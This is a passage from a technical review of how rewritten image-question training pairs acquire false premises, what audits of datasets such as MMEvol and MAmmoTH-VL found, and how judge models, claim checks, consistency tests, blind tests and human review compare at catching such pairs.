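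In both cases the question ends up with a false premise, as it does after drift, but the researchers know which premise is false. *Judge Before Answer* uses that knowledge to write training answers that identify the error. *FPCO-Dialog* has no training answers, and its judges use the original wording to decide whether a reply has corrected the premise. An accidental change leaves no such record, so a pipeline has no information showing that "Red" is the wrong kind of answer.

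### Training models to object

Training models on deliberate examples of questions that the image does not support makes them object more. It can also make them reject valid questions, and the size of this effect varies greatly.

*Judge Before Answer* trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B first on worked answers and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for the right verdict, the right format and sound reasoning. Training raised the model's overall score for telling false premises from true ones from 75.9 to 79.5 per cent. The share of its "false" verdicts that were correct rose from 84.0 to 86.2 per cent, and the share of its "true" verdicts that were correct rose from 70.9 to 74.9 per cent.

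If the overall score is plain accuracy, these figures can also be used to calculate how many valid questions were rejected. Let *f* be the share of questions that the untrained model called false. Then 75.9 = 84.0*f* + 70.9(1 − *f*), so *f* is about 0.38. Half the questions therefore had false premises, and the model caught about 64 per cent of them while rejecting 12 per cent of the valid ones. The same calculation for the trained model gives 70 and 11 per cent. The improvement is small, but it did not come from rejecting more valid questions.

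Khayatan and colleagues achieved a much larger change with HalluVL-DPO, which uses direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. To produce many of the pairs, they gave the model a correct or incorrect hint about which objects were in the picture. After training, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected 83.5 per cent of HalluScope's false premises, up from 5.9 per cent, and Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 80.4 per cent, up from 58.0 per cent.

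The cost shows up on CP-Bench, an existing test with 750 valid questions and 750 with false premises.

| Model and training | False premises rejected, before → after (%) | Valid questions accepted, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, *Judge Before Answer* (calculated above) | 64 → 70 | 88 → 89 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, HalluVL-DPO (CP-Bench) | 0.5 → 71.2 | 100 → 75.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, HalluVL-DPO (CP-Bench) | 19.2 → 63.4 | 88.0 → 75.3 |

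The untrained LLaVA-1.5 accepted almost every question, so its perfect score on valid ones meant little. After training, both models rejected about a quarter of the valid questions. Some of those replies may have been cautious rather than wrong, because the scoring treated "I can't tell" as a rejection. Khayatan and colleagues had trained the models on as many valid questions as false-premise ones, but this was evidently not enough to prevent the over-rejection.

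Xiao and colleagues also used preference training, on true and false versions of detailed questions. InternVL3.5-14B's score on questions about several relations rose from 47.0 to 71.2 per cent. The model scored only when it answered both versions correctly, so rejecting every question could not have raised its score. On the "what" questions, its score rose only from 21.8 to 30.1 per cent.

### What this implies for a data pipeline

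These results suggest that a developer should not rely on the answering model to catch a rewriter's mistakes. If a share *d* of rewritten questions have false premises and the answering model rejects a share *r* of those, the false-premise questions it misses make up *d*(1 − *r*) of all rewritten questions. With hypothetical values of 5 per cent for *d* and 40 per cent for *r*, that would be 3 per cent.

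A model that rejects more questions is not automatically better, because most questions in a reasonable pipeline are valid. If 50 of 1,000 rewritten questions had false premises and Qwen2-VL-7B's rates on CP-Bench applied, HalluVL-DPO training would lead the model to reject about 22 more of the bad questions, but also about 120 more of the good ones. If the developer discards every rejected question, the main effect is wasted data. If the replies go into the dataset, some of them will deny things that are plainly in the picture.

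Real pipelines differ from these tests in ways that could raise or lower the rates. The researchers chose many of their false premises to be tempting, whereas a rewriter's mistakes may sometimes be easier to spot. A developer can also tell the answering model to check the premises first, which these tests generally did not do. But many pipelines ask for a short answer, which leaves little room for an objection, and some retry a question after an apology, as *WizardLM* does with text.

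The rewriter and the answering model are often the same model, which may be the biggest difference from the tests. In the tests, the false premise usually comes from someone else, so the tested model has a fresh chance to notice the error. A model that has just mistaken a shadow for a mug and written a question about it may well make the same mistake when it answers. None of these studies measured how often that happens. They also don't show how training on such question-answer pairs affects a model, or how a benchmark with "Red" as its stored answer would score a model that objected.

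## How often do rewritten pairs lose the image's support?

The most direct evidence comes from *MMEvol*, which adapts Evol-Instruct to images. Experts checked 450 of its rewritten pairs and rejected 45, or 10 per cent. They could reject a pair for any fault in the question or the answer, so the share with false premises is unknown. Audits of other datasets found failure rates between about 2 and 12 per cent, but they checked different things, and none counted false premises separately.

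### Three kinds of rewriting

*MMEvol* warns that repeated rounds of Evol-Instruct on image data tend to produce simple restatements and material unrelated to the picture. To prevent this, the researchers changed the prompts and added a filter. They started with 163,000 samples. Most came from Liu and colleagues' data and a collection of detailed captions, and 30,000 covered charts, documents, science and mathematics. GPT-4o mini rewrote them over three rounds, and 447,000 samples remained after filtering.

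Each prompt contains a caption, the coordinates of objects in the picture and the existing pair, with notes on the objects, skills and steps that the pair involves. The rewriter then follows one of three sets of instructions, chosen at random:

- Perceptual rewriting creates a new pair of similar difficulty about something less prominent. In one example, a question about the number of people becomes a question about the number and colours of some distant flags.
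- Reasoning rewriting makes the pair harder. The rewriter has to bring in one or two new categories of visual object. If the question takes only a few steps to answer, it also has to add constraints and requirements until the question takes more.
- Interactive rewriting changes the form of the task, for example to multiple choice or a request for a poem.

The full prompts for perceptual and reasoning rewriting require the rewriter to keep everything consistent with the image, check descriptions against it and use only the coordinates it has. The rewriter must also avoid questions about counts or positions unless it has accurate data on where the objects are.

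These rules sometimes fail, even in the examples printed to illustrate the method. In one original pair, the question is how many zebras are in the foreground of a picture, and the answer is three. The interactive rewrite changes the question to whether the foreground or the background has more zebras, but keeps the old answer word for word, so it no longer answers the question. In another pair, the total is given as twelve, so the answer should be the background.

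In a second example, the original answer lists the legible words on some signboards and notes that the rest are not visible. The rewritten answer suggests that the unclear text "could be" the name on a neighbouring sign, because the two signs seem to share other words. The guess may be right, but the picture can't confirm it. In a third, a question about how the sky affects the atmosphere of a scene is rewritten to ask how the sky contributes to the "functional significance" of a clock tower. The stored answer repeats this odd premise and credits the sky with drawing attention to the tower.

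### What the filter rewards

After each round, a judge model compares every rewritten pair with its original. It decides whether the pair has improved and scores its difficulty and complexity from 1 to 10. *MMEvol* calls this step instruction elimination, because pairs that have not improved are dropped. The full prompt lists five criteria:

- longer pairs count as more complex;
- so do pairs with more sophisticated language or concepts;
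- so do pairs with more objects, scenes and spatial relationships;
- so do pairs in varied or creative formats;
- a pair that someone could answer without visual information scores 0 and counts as no improvement.

None of these criteria covers whether the question's premises are true or its answer is right. A rewrite that added a non-existent mug beside the kettle could gain points for the extra object and the spatial relationship. It would also satisfy the last criterion, because a reader would still need the picture to find the kettle's colour. However, the prompt describes the criteria as "for reference purposes only", so the judge model may still sometimes reject a false pair.

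### The audit of 450 pairs

To check GPT-4o mini's rewriting, the researchers chose 30 images of varied types and five existing pairs for each. The model rewrote each pair once in each of the three ways, producing 450 new pairs. Five experts each scored the pairs for six images, giving every question and every answer a 0 or 1. A 0 for either made the pair invalid.

The experts accepted 134 of the 150 perceptual rewrites, 133 of the interactive ones and 138 of the reasoning ones. Reasoning rewriting did best even though it has to add objects and constraints, but the gap between best and worst is only five pairs, which could easily be chance.

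If the 450 results were independent, the standard error of the 10 per cent failure rate would be √(0.1 × 0.9 / 450), or 1.4 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval would be 7.2–12.8 per cent. The results are not fully independent, because each image accounts for 15 pairs. Nine images had no failures, and three had four each. Treating the 30 images as the sample widens the interval slightly, to 6.7–13.3 per cent.

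Differences between the experts may matter more. One rejected 5 of 90 pairs and another rejected 13. No two experts scored the same image, so it is unclear whether the second expert had harder images or was stricter. The experts may also have accepted some partly false questions, as the crowd workers in the study by Shah and colleagues often did.

The experts also judged the filter and found it right about 94 per cent of the time. If they applied the same standard of validity, that is only about four percentage points better than accepting every pair, since 405 of the 450 pairs were good. The filter made 25 mistakes, but the published scores do not separate bad pairs it accepted from good pairs it rejected. The share of bad pairs among those it accepted could therefore be anywhere from zero, if all 25 mistakes were good pairs rejected, to about 6 per cent, if all 25 were bad pairs accepted.

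### What happens over three rounds

The audit covers a single rewrite of each pair, but the full pipeline ran for three rounds. If each round spoiled 10 per cent of the remaining good pairs, with no filter and no repairs, about 73 per cent (0.9³) would still be good after three rounds. With the filter, assuming the worst case of 6 per cent bad pairs after each round, about 84 per cent would still be good.

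The real figure could be higher than 73 per cent. If the same difficult pairs failed in every round, 90 per cent would still be supported by their images even without a filter, and failures cluster by image, which suggests that some pictures are harder than others. Perceptual rewriting also writes a new question, so it can replace a bad pair with a good one. The figure could also be lower, because later rounds start from longer and more complicated pairs, which may be easier to get wrong. *MMEvol* has no separate audit of the second and third rounds, so 73 per cent is only an illustration.

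### Signs of harm in training

The researchers also trained models on different versions of the data. One of their seven tests was POPE, the test of object recognition.

| Training data | POPE | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 84.8 | 44.0 |
| Perceptual rewriting | 85.0 | 44.9 |
| Perceptual and interactive rewriting | 83.8 | 45.8 |
| All three kinds of rewriting | 83.6 | 47.6 |
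| All three kinds, with the filter | 86.5 | 48.7 |

Without the filter, rewriting lowered the POPE score by 1.2 points even though it raised the average score by 3.6. *MMEvol* attributes the drop to harmful data from failed rewrites. This explanation is consistent with the audit but does not specify what was wrong with those rewrites.

Most of the drop appeared when the researchers added interactive rewriting. Adding reasoning rewriting, which requires new objects, lowered the score by only another 0.2 points. The table therefore gives little evidence that instructions to add objects caused the drop, although each kind of rewriting might have had a different effect if the researchers had added them in another order.

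The changes are also small. *RePOPE* (2025), a study of labelling errors in POPE, reports that the usual version of the test has three sets of 3,000 questions about the same 500 images. If the score is plain accuracy, a drop of 1.2 points is 36 answers in each set, and differences between training runs could account for some of that. The filter's gain of 2.9 points is larger, but its criteria do not test whether a pair is true, so some of the gain may come from removing pairs that did not need the image. POPE's questions cover only whether objects are present, so the scores would not show any harm from pairs that give false colours or positions.

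### Why rejection rates can mislead

Some projects discard far more than 10 per cent of their generated pairs. In *Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark about scenes photographed from two viewpoints. They had GPT-4o describe people and objects in 24,564 images. They then used templates to turn these descriptions into 111,671 question-answer pairs, of which only 4,800 remained after human review.

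The researchers removed questions for several reasons, so the 96 per cent figure does not measure how many pairs were unsupported. To keep the benchmark varied, they kept at most two sets of questions per category for each pair of images, so they may have discarded many sound questions. They also removed questions that were too easy, questions about vague subjects such as "something", and any on which the reviewers could not agree. They made all six questions in a set from the same two descriptions, so one bad description could affect several questions.

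Park and colleagues estimate that people edited about 70 per cent of the pairs that survived. The edits included grammar and clearer descriptions as well as wrong answers, so this is not an error rate either. The reviewers' notes give a better idea of what GPT-4o got wrong. Its descriptions often fitted more than one thing, such as "on the table" when several objects were on the table. Some counting questions, such as how many hands a person has, could be answered without the picture. But the pairs came from templates, so these faults are little evidence of how often a rewriter changes an existing question's premises.

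Rejections by a judge model are no easier to interpret. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Oasis*, gave a vision-language model an image with no written request and let it produce whatever a user might plausibly ask. Models then scored each question from 1 to 5 on four tests:

- whether the image contains all the information needed to answer;
- whether the question is clear;
- whether its content matches the image;
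- whether it makes sense as language.

Only 50.9 per cent of the questions passed. The tests of sufficient information and matching content directly assess whether an image supports a question, but the overall rate also reflects whether questions are clear and make sense. It also depends on the passing threshold the researchers chose. Guo and colleagues' rejection rates have the same limitation because they also come from a judge model. None of these rates can replace a human audit of rewritten questions.

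### Do any audits isolate changed premises?

Several other teams have had people check samples of generated questions. *Tinted Frames* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing rewriting. It used GPT-5.1 to convert existing visual questions between open, yes-or-no and multiple-choice formats. *BLEnD-Vis* (2025), a benchmark of cultural knowledge, used automatically rephrased question templates. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *WOVEN* (2026) generated new questions instead, and those in *WOVEN* were about artificially generated videos.

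| Source | What people checked | Failure rate (%) | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MMEvol* | 450 rewritten pairs | 10 | Any invalid question or answer |
| Fan and colleagues | Conversions to yes-or-no questions | 3.1 and 4.6 | The question was about a different object or region |
| Fan and colleagues | Five kinds of conversion | 3.5 to 7.8 | Wrong answer |
| *BLEnD-Vis* | 320 rephrased templates | 12.2 | Bad rephrasing, often a change of meaning or poor grammar |
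| *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* | 200 generated pairs | 9.5 to 10.7 | Unclear question |
| *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* | The same 200 pairs | 3.5 to 5.4 | Answer not supported by the source text |
| *WOVEN* | 250 generated questions | At most 2 | Wrong stored answer |

The figures that come closest to measuring changed premises are 3.1 per cent for questions that were originally open and 4.6 per cent for those that were originally multiple-choice. Fan and colleagues asked people whether each yes-or-no question was still about the same thing as the original. In their example of a failure, a question about the colour of a cake becomes "Is the candy purple?" Each figure comes from about 100 samples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 per cent for the open questions and from 2 to 11 per cent for the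 multiple-choice ones.

Even so, changing the object does not necessarily create a false premise. If there is candy in the picture, the new question is about the wrong object but has no false premise. Checking only that the object is the same could also pass a question that was still about the cake but wrongly described it as beside a mug.

GPT-5.1 also had an easier task than most rewriters. It only had to change the format, not add detail, and for one of the two source datasets it had reference labels for the objects and their relationships. The audit did not cover the multiple-choice questions that a program made open by deleting the options. Fan and colleagues considered a check unnecessary because a question without its options is naturally open, but deleting the options can leave a question with no single answer, as with the athlete who plays "a similar sport".

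The remaining audits are less relevant to whether images support the rewritten questions. The reviewers for *BLEnD-Vis* compared each rephrased template with the original wording, without reference to an image. The reviewers for *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* compared answers with Wikipedia text, and most of the answers they faulted were incomplete, such as "coconut" for "lentils and coconut". For *WOVEN*, two annotators answered 250 questions without seeing the stored answers. On five questions, both chose the same option, and it differed from the stored answer. This method is good for finding wrong answers, but it could miss a false premise shared by every option.

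Shah and colleagues came close to collecting the missing data. In one part of their study, models that could see the image added visual details or spatial relationships to 995 human-written questions. Three crowd workers then judged whether each addition preserved the original answer, and if most said no, the researchers used a worker's correction. But the workers' task was to judge the answer, so they could approve a false detail that left it unchanged.

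Newer models may well make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o mini did for *MMEvol*, but they still make some. *VISTAQA* (2026) shows examples in which GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, asked to generate visual question-answer pairs, miscounted cushions and the pips on dice or wrote questions that contained their own answers. The examples don't show how common such mistakes are.

Some audits at least separate faults in the question from faults in the answer. For *MindEdit-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, annotators corrected a pair if only its answer was wrong and rejected it if the question was faulty. For *DrawEduMath* (2025), which contains questions about pupils' handwritten mathematics, annotators judged separately whether the image could answer each question and whether the stored answer was correct. The same checks on rewritten pairs would distinguish a question the image cannot answer,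 such as one about the kettle's price, from an answer that gives the wrong colour. To count false premises, annotators would also have to check each question's assumptions against the image.

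## How can unsupported pairs be detected?

Developers have five main ways to find bad pairs before they reach a dataset:

- a judge model looks at the image and accepts or rejects the pair as a whole;
- a claim check splits the pair into short factual claims and puts each one to a model separately;
- an agreement test asks a model the same question several times and compares the answers;
- a blind test asks the question without the image, to find out whether the image makes any difference;
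- people look at the picture and read the pair.

The table shows results for the invented kettle pairs under all five methods. The photograph shows a red kettle with a black lid, a toaster to its left, and nothing else on the worktop. The results are what a reasonably capable model would be expected to produce, not measurements.

| Question and stored answer | Judge model | Claim check | Agreement | Blind test | Human review |
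|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can you tell me the kettle's colour? Red | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| What colour is the kettle beside the mug? Red | Could go either way | Reject | Pass | Pass | Reject, if the reviewer checks for a mug |
| What colour is the kettle's lid? Red | Reject | Reject | Reject | Pass | Reject |
| How much did the kettle cost? £40 | Reject | Could go either way | Reject | Pass | Reject |
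| What stands to the left of the kettle? A toaster | Pass | Pass | Pass | May reject | Pass |

The mug pair is the hardest to catch, because only the claim check asks about the mug as a matter of course.

### A rewriter that judges its own work

The MAmmoTH-VL collection is the best-documented case of a judge model filtering rewritten pairs. Guo and colleagues rewrote captions with a text-only model, Llama-3-70B, because they found that text-only models produced more varied and complex instructions. They rewrote everything else with InternVL2-Llama3-76B, an open vision-language model.

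Each type of data had its own prompt. The prompts for general questions and charts call for questions "substantially more intricate than the original", and for answers that include case studies, hypothetical scenarios and future developments, little of which can be checked against the image. The stricter prompt for text in images limits the answers to information in the original pairs. For mathematics, the model keeps the question and writes out the working.

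The caption prompt includes a sample answer that goes beyond its caption. The caption describes a street scene with one person walking by. According to the sample answer, this person is "intentionally avoiding eye contact" with the others. The prompt therefore gave the rewriter an example of the fault that the filter was supposed to catch.

The researchers read some of the output and found hallucinations, especially about charts and text in images. Human review of the whole collection would have cost too much, so they had InternVL2-Llama3-76B check every pair against its image. They reasoned that a model is better at checking a statement than at producing one.

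The filtering prompt tells the judge to check whether the question relates to the image, whether the answer fits the question, and whether both are accurate. In principle, this covers false premises, which *MMEvol*'s elimination step does not. But the judge can reply only "Yes" or "No", so its verdicts do not show what was wrong with a rejected pair.

| Type of data | Rewritten pairs (millions) | Rejected (%) |
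|---|---|---|
| Text in images | 1.10 | 54.9 |
| Charts | 7.33 | 48.4 |
| Captions | 0.24 | 18.3 |
| Mathematics | 0.59 | 12.3 |
| Other | 1.32 | 10.4 |
| General questions | 1.73 | 8.2 |

The judge rejected about 37 per cent of 12.3 million pairs, and charts made up nearly four fifths of the rejections. The low rejection rate for general questions could mean that those rewrites were better, or that the judge missed more of their faults.

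Guo and colleagues print four failed rewrites, which call for different checks. One uses an advertisement for a Northgate 286 computer. The original question asked for the amount on the page, and the answer was 1999. The rewrite asks which features would persuade a customer who wants high-performance graphics, and the answer recommends the computer's "Super VGA Graphics" and its "Northgate Graphics Card". The advertisement mentions neither, so a judge could catch this by searching the page for the two phrases.

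The other three are the favourability chart, the geometry problem and the smartphone armband described earlier. To catch the chart error, a judge has to read eight numbers and recalculate two averages. The geometry problem's final answer is right, but there is an error in the working. For the armband, the judge only has to notice that no picture can establish next quarter's sales.

### How well the judge agreed with people

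To test the filter, Guo and colleagues had three people and the judge each label 60 pairs as good or bad. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of pairs on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

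The three people's kappas with one another were 0.70, 0.53 and 0.42, an average of 0.55. When the researchers substituted the model for each person in turn, the average rose to 0.64, which still includes the agreement between the two remaining people. The model's kappas with the three people were 0.73, 0.70 and 0.63, an average of 0.69, so on average it agreed with them more than they agreed with one another.

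That is a good result for a filter, but 60 pairs is a small sample, and kappa does not show which kind of mistake the judge makes. Suppose 10 per cent of pairs are bad and the human labels are correct. A judge that caught 60 per cent of the bad pairs and wrongly rejected 1 per cent of the good ones would have a kappa of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.69 for a judge that caught 94 per cent and wrongly rejected 7 per cent. However, the first judge would let through nearly seven times as many bad pairs.

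### How much of the improvement was grounding?

Guo and colleagues also trained a small model, built on Qwen2.5-1.5B, on a million pairs from before filtering and a million from after. The table also includes scores from a related experiment with the original, unrewritten data.

| Benchmark | Original data | Rewritten, before filter | Rewritten, after filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 56.5 | 26.8 | 63.0 |
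| MMStar | 43.3 | 14.0 | 44.6 |
| DocVQA | 76.6 | 71.7 | 76.5 |
| MMMU-Pro Vision | 13.0 | 15.5 | 13.7 |
| Average of fifteen | 48.3 | 42.6 | 49.9 |

The rewritten data did worse than the original data without the filter and slightly better with it. But ChartQA and MMStar account for about 62 per cent of the filter's total gain. On the other thirteen benchmarks, the average rose from 46.1 to 49.3.

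The MMStar score of 14.0 is suspiciously low. MMStar questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent, and poor image understanding alone should not push a model well below that. More likely, many of the model's replies did not name an option in a form that the scoring program recognised. If the filter removed garbled or badly formatted pairs, the score would recover even if the model's image understanding had not improved.

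Something similar may have happened on ChartQA, which expects short answers. But the same model scored 71.7 on DocVQA, where answers are also short, so it could still answer briefly. Training on misread charts is also a plausible cause, since the judge rejected nearly half of the chart pairs. The published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Filtering also reduced the share of charts among the rewritten pairs from 60 to 49 per cent. If the million-pair samples had the same proportions, some of the gain may have come from a better balance of subjects. The experiment is good evidence that the filter improved the data in general, but it does not measure how many false premises or wrong answers the filter removed.

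### What judge models overlook

*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) tested four judge models on more than 4,000 outputs with deliberate errors of 40 kinds, in tasks that included visual question answering and image generation. In some cases, the judges missed more than half of the errors. They had particular trouble with spatial relations and fine detail, and often missed content that contradicted the image. A question about a non-existent mug beside the kettle combines an invented object with a false spatial relation.

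A judge may also rely more on the text than on the image. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) describes a bias towards informative answers. It measures a judge's reliance on the image as its accuracy with the image minus its accuracy without it. If the difference is close to zero, the image adds almost nothing to the judge's accuracy. A developer could run the same comparison on a filter before trusting it.

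This bias also matters for another of Guo and colleagues' results. They had InternVL2-Llama3-76B score 1,000 original and 1,000 rewritten samples for relevance to the image, and they report averages of 4.2 out of 5 for the originals and 4.4 for the rewrites. But the rewrites were also longer and more detailed, and for most types of data the same model had written them. So the higher score is weak evidence that the rewrites matched their images better.

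Stronger judges made checking more effective in *When to Rethink* (2026), where small Qwen2.5-VL models answered visual questions and a separate InternVL3 model labeled each answer "Yes" or "No". But a "No" leads to a new answer to the same question, so this method would keep the question about the kettle beside the mug.

Some newer pipelines examine the question separately. *Vero* (2026) drops a training question if a model flags any of several problems. One of its examples pairs a microscope image of chromosomes with the question "What is the country of citizenship of the subject of this image?", which falsely assumes that the image shows a person. Another asks which collection a painting belongs to, which the painting does not reveal. The filter also checks for ambiguous references and for numbers more precise than the image can support. It should catch the question about the kettle's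 price. The published examples do not show whether it would detect a small false detail in an otherwise sensible question.

Wiedmann and colleagues had models score every training turn from 1 to 5 on formatting, relevance, dependence on the image, and correspondence between question and image. Data that scored higher on image dependence tended to score lower on correspondence, so a developer cannot use one score as a substitute for the other.

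Judges also reject good samples. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which presents questions as images of text, found that its judge gave low scores to flawless samples, possibly because the print was small or the layout dense. The researchers therefore added a manual check. Such false alarms may cause a filter to remove the most detailed images and keep simple ones.

Compute also limits the choice of judge. In *Trust the Model*, Toibazar, Al-Badawi and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 2 billion parameters to imitate the scores that the much larger Gemini 2.0 Flash gave to 5,000 image-caption pairs, after reviewing those scores by hand. A small judge takes little compute to run, but any error that both the larger model and the reviewers missed becomes part of its training. This one scores captions, so a version for questions would need examples of false premises.

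### Checking one claim at a time

A claim check makes the judge's task narrower. For the mug pair, a model or parser first lists what the question assumes, much as Mahendru and colleagues did with their tuples, and then adds the stored answer:

1. There is a kettle.
2. There is a mug.
3. The kettle is beside the mug.
4. The kettle is red.

A vision-language model checks each claim against the image, and the pair passes only if every claim does. Heakl and colleagues use this rule, but they take the claims from the program that wrote the question rather than from an analysis of the finished wording.

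The main advantage of a claim check is that it makes the model consider the mug directly. Khayatan and colleagues found that models are better at saying that an object is absent than at rejecting a question that assumes it is there, so a claim check gives the model the easier task.

However, it depends on a complete list of claims. If the model that extracts the claims leaves out the mug, no later step will check for it. Some premises are easy to overlook because no single word states them. "The kettle" normally implies that there is only one, so the question becomes ambiguous if there are two. A parser may also make the opposite error and treat what the question asks as a premise. If it extracts "the little girl is moving" from "Is the little girl moving?", the checker will reject a correct pair whose answer is "No".

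A checker that considers only premises will wrongly pass the pair with the price question, because the kettle exists and presumably had a price, so the premises are true. Adding the claim "The kettle cost £40" helps only if the checker treats an unverifiable claim as a failure. If it can answer only "yes" or "no", it may guess, so a third option, "cannot tell from the image", would suit this case better.

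False alarms also become more likely as the number of claims grows. If the checker wrongly rejected 2 per cent of true claims, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 per cent, of good pairs with four claims, and about 15 per cent of those with eight. Rewriting tends to produce heavily embellished questions, which have the most claims and so would be wrongly rejected most often. That may be acceptable, since those questions also have more places for an error.

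### Asking the question again

An early remedy was to replace the answer. *VIGC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) used a vision-language model to generate questions and answers, then fed each question back to the same model for a new answer. The model wrote this answer in stages, keeping the first sentence, processing the image again in light of it, and continuing from there. The researchers wanted to stop long answers from drifting away from the image as the model gave more weight to its own text.

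They found this useful for detailed descriptions but less useful for conversations and reasoning. The correction step also takes the question as given. It might change the colour of the kettle's lid from red to black, but it would answer the mug question again without checking whether there was a mug.

*TextSquare* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) filtered question-answer pairs partly by checking whether repeated answers agreed. Gemini Pro wrote questions, answers and reasoning about 3.8 million images that contained text. Gemini Pro and other models then judged whether each question was meaningful and its answer good enough. Next, Gemini Pro answered the questions again in two consistency tests. One test compared its answers under differently worded prompts. The other compared its answers when the prompt included its earlier reasoning, when it included worked examples or instructions to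 reason, and when it had no extra context. The researchers dropped any pair whose answers differed in meaning. Of 20 million pairs, 9.1 million passed all the filters.

Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree is a good way to expose guesses. If the model can't determine what the kettle cost, it may answer £25 one time and £60 the next. But if it makes the same mistake every time, its answers will still agree. Heakl and colleagues illustrate this problem with a picture of one mug. Three out of five answers give the number as two, so a majority vote stores the wrong number and discards the right one.

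People also checked the labels for 500 generated questions. Among the questions that each method kept, 76.4 per cent of the majority-vote answers were correct, compared with 82.2 per cent of the answers chosen by a model judge. These figures measure wrong answers and do not show how many of the questions had false premises.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, worked out when agreement can be trusted. Let *P*(*a*) be the probability that a model gives answer *a*, let *a*\* be the correct answer, and let β be the probability of the most common wrong answer. Their argument depends on how widely the model's errors are spread. Suppose that, for some number *L* of at least 1,

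β ≤ (1 − *P*(*a*\*)) / *L*

Since 1 − *P*(*a*\*) is at most 1, no wrong answer can have a probability above 1/*L*. If the most common answer has a higher probability, it must be correct. Agreement above one half is therefore enough to show that an answer is correct when errors divide evenly between two wrong answers (*L* = 2), but even unanimous agreement is not enough when the model always makes the same error (*L* = 1).

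To estimate *L*, they drew the same chart data in eight visual styles and asked three models the same question about each version. Where the most common answer was wrong, the median *L* was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. These medians correspond to thresholds of 67 to 75 per cent agreement, and half of these cases would need a higher threshold. The charts were synthetic and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact thresholds may not apply to photographs or newer systems.

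Asking a question only a few times also makes agreement look stronger than it is. If a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, each has a true share of 50 per cent. But in three attempts, the more common answer has a share of at least two thirds, and averages 75 per cent.

This argument applies only to questions that have a correct answer, so it doesn't cover the mug question. A model that ignores the mug will answer "Red" whatever the prompt, and so match the stored answer. High agreement here confirms only the colour of the kettle, not anything about the mug.

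Comparing different models has the same limit. *DatBench* (2026), which cleans up existing benchmarks, first finds the questions that all 27 of its test models got wrong. It then gives each question and its stored answer to GPT-5.2, which decides whether the label is wrong, the question is ambiguous or the image is too blurred. The question about the kettle's lid would come up for review, because good models would answer "Black" and the stored answer is "Red", but the mug pair would not, because every model that accepted the premise would be marked correct.

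### Taking the image away

A blind test, which gives models each question without its image, finds questions that a model can answer from general knowledge or habit. *DatBench* gives "What color is the toilet?" as an example, since most toilets are white. It ran the test on 27 models and discarded any open question that even one model got right. It allowed more correct guesses for multiple-choice questions and others with few possible answers. More than 70 per cent of the VQA v2 questions could be answered without the image.

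A strict rule like this depends heavily on the number of models. If each of 27 models had an independent 5 per cent chance of guessing an answer, at least one would succeed 75 per cent of the time. Real models share biases, so their guesses overlap and the true figure would be lower. Even so, a developer who adds models will reject more questions.

The test has several variations. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) replaces the picture with a plain white canvas and removes a question if any of the models under study answers it correctly. Heakl and colleagues let one model guess four times and drop the question if more than half the guesses are right. Peng and colleagues use a version that takes less computation, in which a model reads the question and decides whether it needs an image, without trying to answer it. This version would probably keep the question about the toilet, because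 it asks about something visible.

None of these versions tests whether a question's premise is true. Without the image, a model might guess that the kettle beside the mug is silver. That guess does not match the answer "Red", so the pair passes. Passing shows that the answer is hard to guess, which can be the case even when half of the question is invented.

The blind test even tends to favour wrong answers. A blind model would probably predict that a kettle's lid is black or silver, so the incorrect answer "Red" passes. It might also predict that a toaster stands next to the kettle, in which case the correct pair would fail. A developer who used only a blind test could therefore end up with a higher share of wrong answers than before. The test is useful after other checks have established that the pair is sound.

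### Human review

People can catch every fault in the kettle table if they look for it. A reviewer may still approve the mug pair, given the tolerance for harmless false details that Shah and colleagues found. Asking reviewers separately whether the premises are true, whether the answer is correct, and whether the image can establish that answer would make this less likely.

Reviewers also disagree, as Guo and colleagues' three did even when choosing only between good and bad. Having several people judge each pair helps but multiplies the cost, so developers usually save full human review for test data. *Knowing What Not to Answer* (2026), a dataset about when models should decline, applied an automatic filter to all its data and then had crowd workers verify every item in the test set. Developers rarely check every item in training sets as large as MAmmoTH-VL, where human reviewers are more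 useful for measuring how well the automatic filter works.

### How many bad pairs get past a filter

Three numbers determine how clean a filtered dataset is. Let *b* be the share of pairs that are bad before filtering, *s* the share of bad pairs that the filter catches, and *f* the share of good pairs that it wrongly rejects. Out of *N* pairs, the filter keeps *Nb*(1 − *s*) bad ones and *N*(1 − *b*)(1 − *f*) good ones. The bad share of what remains is therefore

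*b*(1 − *s*) / [*b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

| Bad before (*b*) | Caught (*s*) | False alarms (*f*) | Bad after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 50% | 6% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 6.5% |
| 40% | 50% | 6% | 26.2% |

The detection rate matters most when filtering out unsupported pairs. False alarms discard good data but have little effect on the share of unsupported pairs that remains. A weak filter does little to improve a dataset that started with many unsupported pairs.

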